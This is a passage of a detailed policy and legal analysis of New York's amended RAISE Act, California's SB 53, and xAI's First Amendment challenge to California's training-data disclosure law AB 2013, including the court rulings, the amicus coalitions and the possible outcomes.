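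Hochul signed the June bill on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. The Senate passed the chapter amendment 58 to 1 on January 28, 2026, and the Assembly passed it on March 11, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. She signed the amendment on March 27. The June text was due to take effect on March 19, ninety days after the first signing, so its release ban may technically have been in force for eight days before the amendment replaced it and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

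The final version below comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | June 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
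| Distilled models | Frontier models if they cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Release | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban based on risk; large developers must first file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the oversight costs |
| Safety document | Must describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce risk | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten topics; the developer must follow it |
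| Harm covered | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Incidents | Report in 72 hours; includes malicious use and theft of weights that show increased risk | Report in 72 hours; theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury |
| Enforcement | Fines up to $10 million, then $30 million; injunctions | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; no provision for injunctions |
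| New rules | No rulemaking power | The new office may write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements |

The final text is much easier for open developers to comply with. They no longer have to decide whether a stranger's fine-tuning makes a release unlawful. A smaller lab that publishes weights has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so, because the clause on fines names only large frontier developers. Firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models have no duties under the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms.

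Transformer noted that the June bill's spending test would have covered companies that train very large models but earn nothing, as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence was thought to be doing. Under the final text's revenue threshold, such a company has only the lighter duties until it earns enough.

Gounardes's office called the result "nation-leading" in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). That fairly described the deadline and the new office, but both sponsors had lost the ban. Bores had told Transformer in October that he would prefer a federal law but that "the optimal version is one that exists", and the bargain he accepted in December was consistent with that.

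### What explains the rewriting

Hochul gave two reasons for the rewriting. In her signing memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she said that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In a public statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026), she said the law built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Much of the amendment's wording is California's, which supports the second reason.

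Bores probably understood the appeal of copying another state's law. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had copied California's rule exactly in an earlier bill, which limited employers' claims to inventions their workers make in their own time. He said technology companies supported the bill, even though it restricted them, because it created no new work for them.

It is hard to tell whether Hochul yielded to pressure or thought that two states with one standard made sense, because by December companies were themselves asking for a law that matched California's. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against New York bills. In the week Hochul sent back her text, a super PAC began running advertisements against Bores, who was running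 for Congress. The groups that wanted a veto, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, did not get one. President Trump's order against state AI laws came two days after her redline, so it cannot have prompted the substitution, although his plans were already public.

Any influence of the open-source objection is easier to detect where the final law differs from SB 53, because copying California would have removed the release ban and the distillation clause whatever Hochul thought about open models. Most of the important differences make New York's law stricter, including the 72-hour deadline that the AI Alliance had called infeasible. The exemption for university research helps some academics who publish models, but it was already in the June bill.

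One sentence in Hochul's memo seems to address open models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it says that when an outsider has modified a model, the developer's incident report "may describe limitations" on what the developer knows. Trade groups had asked California for an exclusion covering such models and had not got it, so someone may have raised the same worry in Albany. But the amendment does not contain the sentence, and a developer would not need permission to admit what it doesn't know. The open-source objection probably affected New York mainly through California, where Wiener had already dropped the duties that open developers found hardest to meet.

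There is even less sign that the compelled-speech objection influenced Hochul. She removed the ban, which NetChoice had not attacked on First Amendment grounds, and expanded what companies must write and publish. In New York, a developer's framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", a requirement that California had softened in September. The new office can also consider adding publication requirements.

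The filing requirement may also revive the older objection about prior restraint. Deployment includes publishing a model's weights, and a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. The act gives the office no power to refuse a model because it is dangerous, so the rule is much milder than the export licenses in Bernstein. But if a court decided that publishing weights is speech, New York would have to defend a requirement, absent from SB 53, that a company file papers and pay the state before it speaks.

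## December 2025 to December 2026: defending disclosure laws in court

SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act mainly require developers to write and publish documents, so the compelled-speech objection is now the most serious constitutional threat to both. NetChoice listed that objection last in its June 2025 letter to Hochul, but by the end of that year President Trump and a leading AI developer had both raised it.

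Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, called for a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of those laws and identify any that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 was an obvious candidate, and so was the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would still have to persuade a judge to invalidate any law on the list.

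Elon Musk's company xAI went to court first, challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July 2026, traces the threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act to this suit, although xAI did not challenge either law, and mentions no federal action against them. If the courts decide the case on broad First Amendment grounds, the same reasoning could undermine the publishing duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315.

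### What AB 2013 requires

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers the public in California a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or similar content, has had to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The law reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts twelve topics that the summary must cover. They include:

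- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and what they contribute to the system
- what kinds of data they contain and roughly how many data points
- whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether copyright or other intellectual property rights protect any of the material
- whether they include personal information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data, which is data generated for training

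A developer does not have to publish the datasets themselves, the system's architecture or the model weights. The law also has no penalty of its own. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition statute.

AB 2013 requires much less than SB 53 but applies to many more developers. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power and no general exemption for open-weight models. It also counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, and fine-tuning can qualify as substantial modification. The startup in the earlier example, which spends $2 million to remove a model's refusals, has no duties under SB 53, but it would probably have to publish a summary under AB 2013 if it offered its version to the public in California.

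### The suit and the first ruling

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the duty took effect. It claimed that AB 2013 compelled its speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague. It asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued.

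xAI complied with the law anyway. A brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, cites a training-data summary that xAI published around the same time. The summary takes up two pages of the company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a title that matches SB 53's term for its safety document. xAI was apparently challenging the narrower disclosure law while producing the document that the more demanding one requires.

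Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets were. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries, which weakened xAI's case.

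The free-speech claim was a closer question. xAI argued that the judge should apply strict scrutiny because the law favored some viewpoints over others. Bernal saw no plan in the statute to censor models because of their training data, according to excerpts of his order in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because customers may want to know about training data when they choose a model. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI was not likely to win.

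MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as writing in his order that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". A possibility is not enough for a preliminary injunction, but a company may still win the case later with better evidence. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later that month.

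### How courts sort compelled disclosures

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent. The Supreme Court has applied it to companies as well as individuals, and to statements of fact as well as opinions. A law that makes someone speak therefore usually faces strict scrutiny, but the courts treat commercial speech more leniently. For a disclosure law, a judge in the Ninth Circuit asks roughly these questions in turn:

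1. Is the required statement commercial speech? If not, the judge applies strict scrutiny.
2. If it is commercial, is it "purely factual and uncontroversial"? If so, the judge applies a deferential test named after *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).
3. If it is commercial but does not meet that description, the judge applies intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about advertising by an electric utility.

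Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The state required such advertisements to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that commercial speech is protected mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in leaving out facts customers need. Under the resulting test, a disclosure rule must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. LawAI notes that most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that Zauderer applies, so that decision often determines the outcome.

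Lawyers disagree about how far Zauderer extends. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices, argues that the Court has used the test only to correct misleading advertising. The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in 2019, as several other appeals courts had. California's supporters also point to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court cited Zauderer in discussing disclosure rules for social media companies. But the Court was telling lower courts what to consider and did not decide whether the rules were valid, so xAI can still argue that the question is open.

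The meaning of "commercial speech" is equally uncertain. The Supreme Court usually defines it as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. That definition covers advertisements but few compelled disclosures, because a company forced to disclose information usually isn't proposing a transaction. In two recent Ninth Circuit decisions, much depended on how the court handled this mismatch.

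In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another of Musk's companies challenged a California law that made social media platforms report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were probably not commercial speech. The court said a platform's existing rules might be commercial speech, but its opinions about those rules and its reasons for them are different. To fill in the state's categories, a company would have had to take a position on which controversial posts deserve removal. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules were likely to fail it.

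The case is also a reason not to read too much into Bernal's order. In December 2023 the trial judge in *X Corp. v. Bonta* also refused X Corp. an injunction (Shubb, 2023), but the Ninth Circuit reversed him.

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), however, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report details of their prices to a state agency, which publishes them unless they are trade secrets. The court acknowledged that the reports did not fit the usual definition of commercial speech, but treated them as commercial because they contained economic information about particular products on the market. It then applied intermediate scrutiny.

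A list of training data is more like the drug-price reports than the hate-speech reports. SB 53 is harder to classify because it requires companies to describe both what they do with a product and what they think about its dangers.

### SB 53's framework under each test

Suppose a large developer refuses to publish the frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires. Its executives don't believe AI could design a pandemic, and they object to explaining how they measure that risk. The attorney general seeks a fine of up to $1 million, and the company replies that California is compelling its speech.

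California would first argue for deferential review, saying that the framework describes how a company handles a product it sells, much as a platform's existing rules describe how it handles posts. The company writes the framework itself and may add that it considers the risk remote. These facts would help California distinguish the case from *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule requiring cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate. That rule made companies endorse one side of a scientific dispute.

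The company would cite X Corp. to argue that a threshold at which a model becomes catastrophically dangerous is a judgment about an event that has never happened, on which experts disagree, rather than a fact like the number of images in a dataset. Even a company that chooses its own threshold has to publish a view. This is a strong argument, but it applies less to fairly factual parts of the framework, such as how a company protects unreleased weights from theft. How a company decides that a risk is acceptable is much closer to the "opinions" that X Corp. protected.

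If a court applied Zauderer to the whole framework, California would almost certainly win. Publishing safety practices is reasonably related to public safety, and the burden is small for companies that already publish long reports on their models.

Under intermediate scrutiny, California would have to meet the harder *Central Hudson* test by showing that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances that interest and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest. The company would argue that publishing a document prevents nothing, and that the enacted findings mention only "concern" about catastrophic risk. California could reply by citing the warnings that Google and OpenAI have published about their own models, and by arguing that publication lets employees, journalists and customers notice when a company breaks its promises.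 The state would probably win under this test too, but it would need to present evidence, and the lawsuit could take years.

The publication duty would probably fail strict scrutiny. California would have a compelling interest but would also have to show that no less restrictive rule would serve it. SB 53 already has large developers send confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models to the Office of Emergency Services, and the company could argue that the framework could be filed confidentially too. California could answer that outsiders can't check a document they can't read. That is true, but courts applying strict scrutiny rarely accept convenience to the public as a reason for compelling speech.

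Losing the framework requirement would not void all of SB 53. The whistleblower protections and the CalCompute plan do not make any company speak. Incident reports would have a better chance in court than the framework, since they go to a state office and mostly describe events. But the framework is the part of the law that comes closest to a safety duty, because developers have to follow what they publish.

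### Where the power to demand information ends

xAI's best argument is that California's theory has no obvious limit. Customers know less than the seller about almost every product, so a state can nearly always say that a disclosure will reduce the gap. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI observed that shoppers would like to know how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag and how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. If a state's interest in better-informed customers is enough, it could require companies to publish all of this.

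The brief quotes Brett Kavanaugh, who warned before he joined the Supreme Court that there might be "no end to the information" states could demand. He wrote that in a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, in which he agreed with the decision to uphold the labeling requirement. The quotation therefore supports xAI's argument that there must be a limit on what states can demand more than its claim that AB 2013 exceeds that limit.

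California's supporters have only a partial answer. Under the test in their brief, the disclosure must be factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, which excludes many intrusive demands. But the government's interest need only be "more than trivial", a phrase from an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Very few interests are trivial, so a legislature could probably meet that standard even if it required Hermès to explain its waiting list.

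xAI also has a reasonable point about two of the twelve topics. A developer must say how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why it cleaned the data. Answering these takes explanation as well as a list. xAI argues that a state interested in "biased" training data wants to influence a company's editorial choices. The brief for California replies that bias here is a technical problem, and gives the example of a traffic model trained only on weekday data that fails on weekends. This is a good answer for traffic. It is less complete for chatbots, where people do argue about political bias and where the legislature's analysts listed misinformation among AI's harms.

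The facts of xAI's case are less favorable to it. At a February hearing, its lawyers compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets, which makes it harder to deny that a summary of that data resembles an ingredient label. According to Popular AI, California argued on appeal that xAI still had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

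SB 53 would fare differently from AB 2013 on the question of limits. Preventing mass casualties is a much weightier interest than helping people choose a chatbot, and SB 53 applies to only a few very large companies. But the statements it compels are less factual, so if a court upheld AB 2013 because the summaries it requires are plain facts, the company in the example could still make most of its argument against SB 53.

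xAI has a second case, against Colorado, which is less relevant to these laws. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026), it sued over the Colorado AI Act on April 9, 2026. That act contains some disclosure duties, but its main concern is discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. A court could strike down rules about how a system must treat people without saying anything about whether its developer must publish a safety framework.

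### The brief for California

On July 22, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 other signatories filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit. They argue that AB 2013 is an ordinary labeling law. Food companies list ingredients and drug companies list side effects, often against their own commercial interest, and courts have treated such statements as commercial speech. The signatories add that hardly any warning label would count as commercial speech if a company's reluctance were enough to exclude it.

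The brief then asks the court to go further than Bernal did and apply Zauderer. It argues that X Corp. is different because a description of training data does not reveal a company's opinions on a political controversy, and adds that xAI writes its summary in its own words. It lists several interests besides consumer choice, including privacy and the detection of child abuse images in training data. It cites the detailed model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already publish as evidence that the burden is small.

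Bernal had already ruled for California, but applying the Zauderer test instead would give companies less reason to seek injunctions. Transformer explains that even intermediate scrutiny would give them a stronger basis for suing and might delay new laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the nonprofit, worried that repeated requests for injunctions would leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models quickly became more capable.

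The argument helps SB 53 less than it helps AB 2013. The brief calls training-data summaries "quotidian" and stresses that nobody disputes the facts in them, but a catastrophic-risk framework is not quotidian. The points about burden and about companies writing in their own words apply well to SB 53, though the comparison to an ingredient label does not.

### Which civil-liberties groups joined

Ten individuals and 19 organizations signed the brief, including the nonprofit that wrote it. Several had worked on the frontier-model bills. Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, and the Tech Oversight Project had organized parents in support of the RAISE Act. Many of the others campaign for children's safety online, and one represents voice actors.

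Two of the organizations work mainly on civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has worked on privacy since 1994 and says it defends users' speech rights. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group, opposes mass surveillance. Groups like these had reason to distrust SB 1047, which would have let officials demand records about cloud customers. AB 2013 instead makes companies disclose information about themselves, which the public can use to find out whether a model was trained on personal data.

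The individual signatories may matter more to judges. They include several law professors who study the First Amendment, such as Helen Norton, Kyle Langvardt and Margot Kaminski. Lawrence Lessig, whose 2024 letter for SB 1047 did not mention free speech, also signed this detailed First Amendment argument, though it concerns disclosure rather than the publication of weights.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, California's most valuable ally on the speech question, filed its own brief. Because the Institute exists to defend free expression, judges can't easily dismiss it as a group that wants more regulation of AI. According to Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the brief argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that companies' control over information about AI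 leaves the public unable to make informed choices. The sponsors of SB 53 benefit from this argument, though they can't claim to have recruited the Institute.

A news organization also took California's side. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* explains that disclosure laws help reporters do their work. The Center has a stake in the issue, since it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles. In another brief, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a group of researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data.

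The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) did not sign the coalition's brief. Neither did the Center for Democracy & Technology or the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which litigates free-speech cases. The ACLU and EFF had been the civil-liberties groups best placed to help or hurt the backers since 2024, and their absence suggests the backers still had not won them over.

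There is no sign that any of the four filed for xAI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) and Mother Jones name only groups on California's side, but both publishers are on that side and had little reason to mention the other. Even so, the coalition is a better answer to free-speech critics than anything the backers had for SB 1047. The only prominent defense of that bill's constitutionality in 2024 came from three law professors, whereas in 2026 organizations devoted to privacy and free expression told an appeals court that a state may make AI companies disclose facts about their products.

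### The position in December 2026

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared skeptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest raised xAI's strongest point when she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

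The California Chamber of Commerce was one of the groups that challenged two of the state's climate-disclosure laws under the First Amendment, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The Chamber therefore already knew how to make a compelled-speech argument when it lobbied against SB 53, though the legislature's extracts from its letters don't include one.

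The court had not published a decision by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal ends. Because xAI appealed only the refusal of temporary relief, the judges could rule narrowly and leave the constitutional questions for later. The possible rulings would have very different effects on SB 53.

| Ruling on AB 2013 | Likely effect on SB 53 |
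|---|---|
| Upheld for now under Zauderer | Strong support for its factual disclosures; the framework's judgments about risk remain open to challenge |
| Upheld for now under intermediate scrutiny | Defensible, but California would need evidence for each duty a company challenges |
| Upheld for now only because xAI's evidence was too thin | Almost none |
| Blocked as compelled speech under strict scrutiny | The duty to publish a framework would be in serious danger |
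| Blocked because it takes trade secrets or is too vague | Small, since SB 53 lets companies withhold trade secrets and has different wording |

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the coalition's brief, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". He still thought the case was worth the effort because a win for xAI could prevent Congress as well as the states from requiring disclosure.

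A Ninth Circuit ruling would affect the RAISE Act less directly, because it would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York, which follow the Second Circuit. In 2001, the Second Circuit upheld a rule requiring labels on products containing mercury, under the same deferential test that supporters of California's law want. But whether a lamp contains mercury is a simple factual question, while the RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk.
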